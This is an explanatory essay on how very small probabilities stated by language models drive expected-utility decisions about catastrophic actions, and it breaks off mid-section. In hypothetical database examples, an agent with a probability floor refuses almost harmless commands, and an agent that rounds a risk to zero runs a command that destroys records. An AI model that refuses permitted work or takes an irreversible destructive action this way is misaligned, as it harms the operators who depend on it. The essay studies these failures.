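# Very small probabilities stated by language models and their effect on expected-utility calculations about catastrophes

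## How a model's stated probability enters an expected-utility calculation

A large language model can answer a question about the future with a probability, and some software systems use that answer directly in a decision rule. They ask the model how likely each outcome of an action is, multiply each probability by the outcome's utility (a number for how good or bad it would be), and add up the products to get the action's expected utility. They then choose the action with the highest expected utility. A rough probability is enough for most everyday choices, because an error of a few percentage points changes the sum only slightly. But if one outcome is catastrophic or irreversible, the choice can depend on a probability far below one percent, and it is unclear whether a model's answer in that range carries any information about the risk. One view is that such numbers mostly reflect the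 answer scale the model was given, another is that careful derivation can make them meaningful, and a third is that they should not determine the decision at all.

Take an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, that looks after a company's database. It could run a clean-up command that would save staff time worth 20 units of utility. The command might also destroy customer records that have no backup, a loss of 10,000 units. The agent asks a model how likely the irreversible failure is, and the model answers "1%". The expected utility of running the command is then

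0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = 19.8 − 100 = −80.2.

Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent leaves the database alone. If the model had written "0.1%", the sum would have been 19.98 − 10 = +9.98, and the agent would have run the command. Only the stated probability differs between the two calculations. Almost all of the change in the sum comes from the catastrophe term, the contribution of the very bad, unlikely outcome, which is −100 in the first case and −10 in the second. Acting and not acting have equal expected utility at the break-even probability, which is about 0.2% in this example.

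### Stated probability, token probability and frequency

The "1%" in this example is a stated probability, meaning one that the model writes in its answer as a number or phrase. Researchers call it a verbalized probability or verbalized confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a prompt that asks for an answer together with a score between 0 and 1 or an expression such as "highly likely".

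A token probability is the probability a model assigns to a possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) as it produces text one token at a time. It need not match the probability the model states in its text. For example, if an engineer asks "Will this command destroy the records, yes or no?", the model might assign 4% to "yes" but write "1%" when the prompt asks for a percentage.

A model's stated probability differs from a measured frequency. Suppose a tester asks the model the same question about a database 1,000 times, and it writes "1%" in 700 runs and "0.1%" in the other 300. The 70% measures only how often the model gives that answer. A tester can also count how often the agent runs a forbidden command, perhaps 3 times in 10,000 trials, and so estimate a small probability without asking the model for a number. The statistical error in that estimate shrinks with more trials. A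 stated probability is a claim about the world, and repeating the question will not correct it if the model makes the same error each time.

Builders of agents mostly use stated probabilities for practical reasons. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most frontier models do not consistently give users their token probabilities, and that comparing many repeated answers takes too much computation over a long task. Asking for a number takes almost no extra computation, but the paper says the method lacks theoretical grounding. It also reports a pilot with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The pilot measured the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. Across four settings, stated confidence scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and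 two methods based on token probabilities scored between 0.47 and 0.66. The agent failed about half the time in three of the settings. The fourth is closer to the case of a rare failure, because Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of its telecom tasks, and stated confidence scored 0.58 there. Even so, a 3.5% failure rate is far higher than the probabilities of the catastrophes considered in these expected-utility calculations.

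### DeLLMa, an early published design

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early and unusually explicit version of the calculation. DeLLMa is a scaffold, meaning ordinary program code that calls a language model (GPT-4 in most of the experiments) and processes its output. Each of its four steps treats a rare catastrophe differently.

The scaffold first has the model list states of the world by naming factors that matter to the user's goal, such as the climate next season, and a few possible values for each. Each state combines one value from every factor. The farming prompt uses 16 factors with three values each, which makes 3^16, or about 43 million, possible states. Because the prompt asks for the three *most likely* values of each factor, the model can leave out a disaster before assigning it a probability.

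In the forecasting step, the model gives each possible value of a factor one of six labels, from "very likely" down to "very unlikely". A dictionary converts the labels to numbers, and the program rescales these so that the probabilities for each factor sum to 1. The program then assumes the factors are independent and calculates the probability of a state by multiplying the probabilities of its factor values.

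The program draws states at random from this forecast, pairs each with every available action, and has the language model rank the pairs in batches of 32. It then converts the rankings into a utility for each pair using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method. Finally, without using a language model, it averages each action's utilities over the sampled states and returns the action with the highest average.

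Liu and colleagues tested the scaffold on 120 decisions about which fruit a Californian farmer should plant and 120 about which stock to hold for December 2023. It improved accuracy by up to 40% over simpler prompting methods. Neither test penalized wrong forecasts of rare events, so a good score is little evidence of how the scaffold would handle such events.

### What happens to a rare catastrophe in this design

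The six labels put a lower limit on the probability of any listed value. A value's share is smallest when it gets the lowest label and the other two values of its factor both get the highest. Writing v_min and v_max for the numbers behind "very unlikely" and "very likely", the lowest possible share is

v_min / (v_min + 2 × v_max).

Suppose the dictionary assigns 0.05 to "very unlikely" and 0.95 to "very likely". The limit is then 0.05/1.95, or about 2.6%. To reach one in a million, the number for "very unlikely" would have to be about 500,000 times smaller than the number for "very likely", and every event labeled "very unlikely" would then get a probability of about one in a million. In one sample response, GPT-4 called a new pandemic within the month "very unlikely", and it has no lower label for an event a thousand times rarer.

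The stock example includes a factor for natural disasters and other "black swan" events (rare events with very large effects). GPT-4 rated three outcomes: no such event was "likely", a minor impact "somewhat likely" and a major impact "unlikely". If those labels are given illustrative values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, dividing by their sum puts the probability of a major impact within a single month at 0.2/1.6, or 12.5%. Better numbers in the dictionary that converts labels to values would help somewhat, but it is unclear whose usage they should follow. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) finds that models and people attach substantially different numerical levels to verbal markers of uncertainty.

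A state can still get a very small probability if it combines several unusual values. Liu and colleagues assumed that factors are independent to simplify computation, so three values at 10% each give a joint probability of 0.1%. This assumption is often poor for disasters. If the same storm cuts the power, floods the backup site and keeps the engineers at home, the joint probability could be close to 10%, a hundred times higher.

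Suppose the forecast is right and the catastrophic state has probability 0.001. The main DeLLMa variants sample 64 states and use the same 64 for every action. The chance that none of them is the catastrophe is 0.999^64, or about 94%, and in those runs it contributes nothing to any action's score. In most of the remaining runs it appears once and gets a weight of 1/64, roughly sixteen times its probability. These errors average out over many runs, but an irreversible decision is based on only one run. A 95% chance of drawing the state at least once would require about 3,000 samples. Liu and colleagues report 10 model calls for a four-action problem with 64 samples per action, and say that calls grow in proportion to the sample size, so 3,000 samples would require roughly 470 calls for one decision.

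Even when a catastrophe is sampled, ranking the outcomes removes most of its weight in the calculation. In the database example, success ranks first, doing nothing second and destroyed records last. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit that order, and they make running the command look better than doing nothing at any failure probability below 50%. With the original utilities, the break-even point is near 0.2%. *Utility Engineering* (2025) notes that consistent preferences over outcomes fix a utility function only up to monotonic transformation, so any numbers that keep the same order fit the preferences equally well.

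The Bradley–Terry model can estimate some of the distances between utilities from rankings, because it assumes that close options will sometimes swap places. The probability that item i beats item j is e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_j)), where u_i and u_j are their utilities. But if an outcome loses every comparison, the rankings don't show how much worse it is than the others. The fit keeps improving as the outcome's utility falls towards minus infinity, so its final value depends on the settings of the fitting procedure. Losing a week's work and losing the whole company would get the same utility if both always came last. DeLLMa's "Top1" variant records even less, because it counts the best item in each batch as beating all the others and treats the rest as equal.

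One could recover the missing utility differences by asking about gambles, for example whether the user would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the records in exchange for the saved time. This works in principle, but it reintroduces the small probabilities that caused the original difficulty.

Later designs remove some of these problems. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) has the model look for the answer that maximizes expected utility, with the utility function written as a formula. The formula must break down into sums and products of simple parts, and the model estimates the expected value of each part separately. In the database example, let X be 1 if the records are lost and 0 otherwise. The utility is then 20 × (1 − X) − 10,000 × X, and the model has to estimate the expected value of X if the command runs, which is the probability that the records are lost. This method keeps the loss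 at 10,000 and needs neither labels nor random samples, but its result depends on a single estimate from the model.

*PlanU* (2025), a method for planning under uncertainty, identifies a different gap in DeLLMa, which makes no use of feedback from its environment, such as rewards. Feedback is a natural way to correct common errors, but an agent that has run a thousand harmless commands has still learned little about a failure that occurs once in 100,000, and it would get no informative feedback until the catastrophe happened.

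### Whether decisions follow the stated number

In a scaffold, code multiplies the model's stated probability by the utility of the outcome, so the probability enters the decision unadjusted. Many agents have no such code and choose an action directly. The probability they state may have no effect on that choice.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered Llama, GPT and Claude models sequences of nine programming contracts. The newest models tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and its decision. The experiment had 512 sequences, and the model could solve half of the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

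Every model was overconfident: the average stated probability of success stayed above 50% even after the model had seen its own failures. Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense *given* those inflated numbers. They grouped the contracts by the model's winnings so far, and for each group found the stated probability that best separated acceptances from refusals. These thresholds reproduced a share of decisions close to 1 for all models. At the threshold a rational agent is indifferent, so

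p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where p is the threshold, w the winnings so far and u the utility of money. Solving this step by step gave each model a utility function, and all of these functions rose with winnings, as they should. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the errors came from the probabilities. GPT 4.1 is the plainest case. Its stated probabilities hardly moved over the nine contracts, and its expected profit remained around zero.

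By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate, and its profits had risen, but its stated probabilities had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues read this as strong risk aversion. Another possible explanation is that the model had learned to discount its own stated probabilities, and its choices alone can't show which explanation is right. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers the losses behind models' choices to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer, and notes that different losses can rationalize the same choice if the subjective probabilities differ. For example, an agent that refuses the database command may believe in a 1% risk of losing 10,000 units or a 0.1% risk of losing 100,000, and the catastrophe term is −100 in both cases.

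The contracts also provide little direct evidence about small probabilities. With $1 to win and $1 to lose, a risk-neutral agent should accept whenever its chance of success exceeds 50%, so it makes no difference whether the chance of failure is 1% or 0.1%. The model also wrote its probability and decision on a single line, probability first, which may have made the two more consistent than they would otherwise be. The experiment is decent evidence that errors in a stated probability affect decisions when the probability is in the middle of the range. Applying this result to very small probabilities is an extrapolation for agents that decide for themselves, but not for a scaffold that does the multiplication in code, because the program calculates expected utility directly from the stated probability.

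### Three kinds of error and three tests

Different kinds of error in a small stated probability push the decision in different directions. The examples below again use a loss of 10,000 units.

A *floor effect* occurs when stated probabilities stop falling at some lowest value although the true risk is lower. Suppose a catastrophe is valued at −10,000 and three commands have true risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, but the model writes "1%" for each. For the safest command, the catastrophe term is then −100 instead of −0.1, so the agent refuses an action that is almost harmless. A model that states only a few different values can cause this effect. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values on one dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly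 95%.

*Rounding to zero* means that a small but real risk appears as exactly zero, either in the model's answer or in the calculation that follows. If the true risk of losing 10,000 units is 1 in 1,000 and the model writes "0%", the calculation leaves out a term of −10. It would also leave out a loss of ten billion units, so this is the more dangerous error when the stakes are very high. DeLLMa's sampling step produces this error even from a correct forecast.

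*Compression* means that stated probabilities span fewer orders of magnitude (factors of ten) than the true ones. For example, a model might state probabilities from 10% down to 0.1% for risks that actually range from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 1,000,000, reducing five orders of magnitude to two. The model still ranks the risks correctly, but its probability for the smallest is a thousand times too high. Compression is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because 1% and 0.1% are about as far apart on that scale as 0.1% and 0.01%. On a percentage scale, all three are close to zero.

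A small stated probability is informative only if it falls when the risk falls. If an engineer adds a backup that removes nine tenths of the danger, the stated probability should drop by about a factor of ten. A model with a floor effect fails this test because its stated probabilities stop falling near some minimum, while a model with compression lowers its stated probability by too little.

The stated probability should also be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such events happen. Of 10,000 events to which a model assigns 0.1%, about ten should occur. Calibration alone is not enough. If one in a hundred events in a collection occurs, a model that answers "1%" for every event is perfectly calibrated on that collection, but its answers don't help identify the dangerous ones.

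Finally, a model that has an estimate of the risk should give the same probability in any notation, whether "0.1%", "0.001" or "1 in 1,000". If it writes "1%" when the prompt asks for a percentage and "1 in 5,000" when the prompt asks for "1 in X", the difference is a format effect. The catastrophe term is −100 with the first prompt, so the agent leaves the database alone, and −2 with the second, so it runs the command.

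## How an error in a small probability changes the decision

Suppose an action gains B units of utility unless a catastrophe with probability p happens, in which case it costs L units. Not acting scores 0. The expected utility of acting is then

EU = (1 − p) × B − p × L = B − p × (B + L).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

p* = B / (B + L).

Acting is the better choice only when p is below the break-even point, p*. For the database command, p* is 20/10,020, the 0.2% mentioned earlier. The examples below use B = 1 and L = 10,000, so p* is 1/10,001, almost exactly 1 in 10,000.

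This formula is undisputed and much older than language models. *The threshold model revisited* describes the version that Pauker and Kassirer developed for medicine, where p is the probability of disease and the threshold is the value of p at which treatment breaks even. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). For the database, the benefit of caution is the avoided loss L and the harm is the forgone gain B, so the threshold is 1/(1 + L/B), which depends only on the ratio of the stakes. When L is much larger than B, the threshold is close to B/L, and a tenfold error in L affects the decision about as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

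The formula also assumes that p stays the same when the stakes change. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found that this assumption failed for six small language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The models gave different probabilities for the same evidence once it was presented with costs, and they chose actions that contradicted their stated probabilities. Fine-tuning reduced both errors substantially. But the costs in these tests never differed by more than ten to one, so the break-even points ran only from 9.1% to 90.9%, and the results don't show how the models would behave at ten thousand to one. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives some reason to expect worse. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, models' choices fell further short of the best policy for their own stated confidence.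 A scaffold that does the multiplication in code keeps the choice consistent with the stated probability, but the stakes may still have distorted that probability.

### Errors in either direction

With B = 1 and L = 10,000, the same stated probability can be harmless for one action and costly for another:

| True risk | Stated probability | True expected utility of acting | Calculated expected utility | Agent's choice | Expected cost of the error |
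|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | +0.9 | −99 | refuses | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | −9 | +1 | acts | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0% | +0.9 | +1 | acts | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | −9 | −99 | refuses | 0 |

An agent that wrongly refuses to act loses at most B, the gain it gives up. If it wrongly acts, its expected loss is p × (B + L) − B, which is 9 units when the true risk p is 0.1% and 99 units when it is 1%. So for a single decision, overstating a small probability is usually safer than understating it.

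This argument for high estimates is weaker than it looks, because an agent makes many decisions. If a model never states a probability below 1%, the agent refuses every action whose possible loss is more than 99 times its gain, however unlikely the loss. It would turn down a thousand commands with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 each and forgo about 900 units. Its operators would probably then remove the check, leaving the agent with no protection against dangerous commands.

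### Why small probabilities need a different kind of accuracy

Expected utility is linear in p, so it is no more sensitive to a given change in p when p is small. Raising p by one percentage point lowers expected utility by 0.01 × (B + L), or about 100 units in this example, whether p goes from 0% to 1% or from 50% to 51%.

Rounding can change the decision because the break-even point is so low. If L equaled B, the break-even point would be 50%, and rounding to the nearest whole percent would move a probability by at most a hundredth of that. When the break-even point is 0.01%, the same rounding can move a probability by fifty times the break-even value. Every risk below 0.5% becomes 0%, including risks almost fifty times too high to accept, and the next available answer, 1%, is a hundred times the break-even value. Answers in whole percentages therefore can't show whether a risk below 0.5%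 is acceptable.

Errors in small probabilities also tend to be multiplicative. An estimate of a rare risk often comes from multiplying several uncertain factors or guessing the order of magnitude, so its error is more naturally described as a factor of ten than as half a percentage point. An estimate near 0.01% can easily be ten times too low, but an estimate near 50% can't, because the true probability would exceed 100%. Errors of the same factor in opposite directions have unequal effects on expected utility. If the estimated risk is at the break-even point, where expected utility is zero, the true expected utility is +0.9 when the risk is ten times lower than estimated and −9 when it is ten times higher.

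### How errors accumulate

A careful scaffold may ask about many possible catastrophes. Suppose the model lists twenty for one action and gives each the lowest probability it ever states, 1%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

If the true risks are 1 in 100,000 each, the real chance is about 0.02%, roughly 900 times lower. The estimated total also grows as the list gets longer. An engineer who splits "the command destroys the records" into twenty causes at 1% each can raise the estimated risk from 1% to 18% without learning anything about the command. DeLLMa's labels would have a similar effect. If each of the 16 factors in its farming prompt included one disastrous value, and each such value received the illustrative minimum of 2.6%, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 34%.

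When a model rounds small probabilities to zero, the errors add up to an underestimate of the total risk. Twenty independent risks of 0.1% give about a 2% chance that at least one occurs, but if the model writes "0%" for each, the calculated total is zero.

#### Averages of scattered estimates

When a model is asked the same question many times and its answers are averaged to reduce error, the highest answer can contribute most of the mean if the errors are multiplicative. For example, if three answers are 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean is 3.7 in 100,000.

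More generally, this kind of scatter can be described by a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve. The mean estimate is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, σ is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the mean is about 14 times the median. If the median estimate is 1 in 100,000, the mean is about 1.4 in 10,000, and using the mean instead of the median changes the agent's decision from acting to refusing.

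Whether to use the mean or the median depends on why the model's answers vary. If the spread reflects real uncertainty about the risk, the mean is correct. Expected utility is linear in p, so averaging it over the plausible risks gives the same result as calculating it once at their mean. But the spread may be only noise, with the true risk near the median, in which case the mean overstates the risk fourteenfold. Repeating the question doesn't settle which case applies.

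A small sample also estimates the mean poorly. About 1% of the estimates in this distribution exceed 200 times the median, and these account for half of the mean. A sample of ten estimates will include none of them about 90% of the time, so its average will usually be too low, even when the mean is the right quantity to use.

#### Repeated risks

A risk of 1 in 10,000 is at the break-even point for a single action in this example. If an agent takes that risk 10,000 times, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

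1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If accidents are reversible, the operator can treat them as a running cost, expecting about one in 10,000 runs, paying for the damage and carrying on. An irreversible accident may leave the operator unable to continue, so the loss in the calculation has to include everything that the agent or its owner would have gained later. Suppose that losing the customer records also ends a business that would have earned another 90,000 units. L is then 100,000, and the break-even probability drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

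Keeping the total risk over 10,000 runs below 1% requires a risk of about one in a million per run. A model's answer is useful here only if it distinguishes one in a million from one in 10,000, and the model could state either as "0%" for a single run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that when deployed products have potentially more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

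Researchers can measure some of these risks directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to match the original. This method can estimate a probability of harmful output of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than sampling from the original model would need. The result is a frequency for each query, so an operator can reasonably multiply it by the number of times users will send that query.

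Multiplying the risk across runs is less safe with a stated probability, because a single number doesn't show how the failures are related. "1 in 10,000" could mean that each run has its own small, independent chance of going wrong, in which case the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is about 63%. It could also mean that the command is almost certainly harmless, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that destroys the records every time. The total risk is then 0.01%, whether the command runs once or 10,000 times.

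### Choosing the option that looks safest

An agent usually compares several actions, and choosing the one with the highest estimated value introduces another error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option's actual value is lower than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

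Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that if estimates are unbiased, the value of the chosen option is not underestimated on average. The agent chooses option i because it has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, j. The true value of i is no higher than that of j. The overestimate for i (its estimated value minus its true value) must therefore be at least as large as the overestimate for j. The overestimate for j averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so the overestimate for i averages zero or more.

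Smith and Winkler calculated how much the option with the highest estimate is overestimated on average when all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The same figures apply to small probabilities if the estimates are unbiased on a logarithmic scale and have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Among ten actions with the same true risk, the one that looks safest looks 10^1.54, or about 35, times safer than it is. With a hundred actions, the factor is about 320.

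Suppose an agent can choose among ten clean-up commands, each with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and an expected utility of −9. The lowest of the ten risk estimates is typically about 1 in 35,000, which gives a calculated expected utility of +0.7. A single estimate would fall below the break-even point about 16% of the time, but at least one of ten would do so about 82% of the time. An agent that keeps generating plans until one passes the test will eventually find one, even if none of them is safe.

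The effect is largest when the true risks are equal. When they differ, the agent more often picks an option that really is safer, and the effect shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made the original numbers too small. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first published. Three commands with true risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 would be an example. The agent would find the safest one 73% of the time, and its choice would still look about 3.5 times safer than it is.

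Shared errors also weaken the optimizer's curse. If a model overstates every risk by a factor of ten, the ranking stays the same, and the agent doesn't favor a command because its risk happened to be underestimated. In the extreme case of a floor effect, where all ten commands receive "1%", there is no curse, but the estimates also give the agent no information for choosing between them.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed about the option before seeing the estimate. Suppose true risks of this kind are centered on 1 in 1,000 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the model's errors have the same spread. Bayes' rule then moves each estimate halfway toward 1 in 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. An estimated risk of 1 in 35,000 becomes about 1 in 6,000, which is above the break-even point, so the agent refuses.

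Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method partly answers Ben-Haim because it can estimate the prior from the group of options itself. If ten estimates differ by no more than the model's usual noise, the true risks are probably similar and the agent should largely ignore the ranking. But comparing the estimates can't reveal an error that all ten share.

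Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, deal with the same bias differently. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes methods that keep two separate estimates of each action's value, one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. An agent could likewise use a second model to estimate the risk of the action that the first model's estimates favored. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

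### When the sum has no limit

So far the loss has been fixed at 10,000 units. Many catastrophes have no obvious worst case, so the expected loss depends on how fast the probabilities fall as the losses grow. Suppose a loss of 10,000 units has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which contributes 1 unit to the expected loss. If each tenfold larger loss is twenty times less likely, the next terms are 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total approaches 2 units. If each is only five times less likely, the next terms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

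In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) argued that some real decisions have this second form. He asked how much consumption a society would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the distant future. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the answer is finite and contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square of that standard deviation, much as the log-normal mean does above. But people have to infer the standard deviation from a finite number of observations, which leaves some probability that it is very large. Averaging over the possible values turns the bell curve into a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only as a power of their size. In Weitzman's model, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially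 along the same tail. This growth outpaces the falling probability, so the expected value is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman made the infinite expected value finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below a minimum, which he derived from the value people place on avoiding death. When he set that value at 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum was about 1% of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it was about 0.1%. The expected value still grows without limit as the assumed value of survival rises. He objected to such limits because the answer depends on a cutoff that nobody knows how to choose.

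Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive, so Nordhaus prefers to assume a very large but finite loss. Some decision rules also use finite losses to limit the catastrophe term.

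The tail must also be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the expected value is infinite only if risk aversion (how steeply the value of an extra unit rises as consumption falls) exceeds one plus the exponent of the tail. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, but Weitzman's own illustration uses 2. These estimates are useful evidence about wars and depressions but weaker evidence about the far tail, because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia and no country in the sample experienced anything like the end of civilization.

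Nordhaus's argument about infinite expected losses is stronger than Weitzman's, at least for a loss with a natural maximum, such as a company's database. A weaker form of Weitzman's concern remains, and Nordhaus accepts it. The sum may converge so slowly that very unlikely outcomes still determine the choice. Nordhaus tests for this by extending the analysis to rarer events and checking whether the best policy keeps changing. For example, a building code based on the worst earthquake in 100 years might require houses to stand 100 meters from a fault. If the distance stays near 100 meters when the planners include the 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes, they can stop extending the analysis. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formalism.

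Errors in stated probabilities can make a finite expected loss look like the dismal case. In the finite example above, each tenfold larger loss is twenty times less likely. If a model compresses probabilities so that they span half as many orders of magnitude, each larger loss appears only about 4.5 times less likely, and the terms in the sum grow instead of shrinking. With a floor effect, each tenfold larger loss adds a term ten times larger than the last. A scaffold could then reach almost any total by querying the model about worse and worse outcomes.

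Nordhaus also observes that the theorem includes no policy choice. If no available policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, those impacts don't affect which policy to choose. The same cancellation can lead an agent to ignore a real danger. Suppose the database command has a 0.1% risk of destroying the records, while leaving the database alone has a 0.001% risk of losing them anyway. Running the command is worse by about 9 units. If the model writes "1%" for both risks, the catastrophe terms cancel, and the agent runs the command to gain 1 unit. The same floor made the agent too cautious when doing nothing scored 0.

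### When the error makes no difference

An error in p, however large, changes the choice and lowers expected utility only if the stated probability and the true risk lie on opposite sides of the break-even point. The reduction then equals (B + L) times the distance between the true risk and the break-even point.

In many decisions, a large error in a small probability does no harm. Suppose a clean-up command saves 1 unit and could lose at most 50, so the break-even probability of that loss is about 2%. If a model's estimate is 1% and the true risk is one in a million, the estimate is 10,000 times too high, but the agent is still right to run the command. If the possible loss is 10 million units, the break-even probability is one in ten million. An agent that can only place the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 should then refuse without narrowing the range, because all of it is above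 the break-even point.

The range of plausible values for the risk has to include unlikely high ones, because they raise the mean. If the risk is log-normally distributed with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, its mean is about 14 times its median. With a break-even point of 1 in 10,000, acting is then worthwhile only if the median is below about 1 in 140,000. A median of 1 in 100,000 is too high, even though it is a tenth of the break-even point, because the mean is about 1 in 7,000.

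In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked a language model to estimate the probabilities in a simulated coding task where the true values were known, then passed its estimates to a standard optimization program. The program's decisions were as good as those based on the true probabilities, and better than the model's own choices.

Neglecting a possibility can do little harm if the error is recoverable. The customer-service agent orders its checks by how often each fault occurred in past cases, so it checks last for a fault that never occurred. A customer who has that fault waits a few turns longer, but the agent still finds it. For the database command, however, estimating the chance of data loss as zero lets the command run, and no later check can restore the records.

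## The view that the numbers mostly reflect the answer scale

When a model writes "1%" for the risk that a clean-up command destroys the customer records, it may be choosing from a few familiar answers for risks that sound small rather than estimating this one. On this view, it might write the same answer if the true risk were ten times higher or a hundred times lower. The catastrophe term in an expected-utility calculation then depends mostly on which answers the prompt allows and which of them are common in text.

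The case for this view is that models use only a small part of the scale a prompt offers, that the numbers they give most often barely change when the scale does, and that two ways of asking the same question can produce almost unrelated answers. The view can hold even if the numbers aren't random, because a model can rank a data-center fire as less likely than a power cut and still have no good basis for writing "0.1%" for the fire instead of "0.001%".

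This view needs evidence that models' answers cluster on round numbers and also that the choice among those numbers depends only weakly on the risk. Clustering alone would not be enough. If a model only ever answered 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, but always chose the value nearest to the true risk on a logarithmic scale, its answers would be off by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2, which is accurate enough for many decisions.

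### Confidence scores from 0 to 100

The clearest evidence of habitual answers comes from Dai and Wang's *Beyond 0–100* (March 2026). They asked six models 3,136 questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Commonest rating (share of answers) | Share of the three commonest | Distinct values used | Accuracy at the commonest rating |
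|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and three values covered 78% to 92% of each model's answers.

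This experiment measured confidence in answers, not estimates of rare events. A blind guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so a model has little reason to state a lower confidence there, which explains part of the unused scale. The ratings were still informative, scoring between 0.74 and 0.88 for ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

The last column is harder to dismiss. A confidence of 100 implies a 0% chance of error, but Gemini was wrong on 21% of the questions it rated 100. If an operator asked "How confident are you that this command is safe?" and the answers had the same error rate, a rating of 100 would leave a term of −2,100 out of the calculation. Quiz questions are much harder for these models than most clean-up commands, so the 21% doesn't apply directly, but the example shows that when a program converts confidence into risk, a model's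 habit of answering 100 has the same effect as rounding the risk to zero.

### What changed when the scale changed

Dai and Wang then varied the scale and measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. For a threshold such as 90% of the scale, let H be the share of right answers rated above it and F the share of wrong answers rated above it. The separation is

Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

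where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a bell curve. If H is 90% and F is 50%, the separation is 1.28. Dividing the separation by a comparable measure of the model's performance on the questions gives its efficiency, and an efficiency of 1 means that the ratings lose none of the available information.

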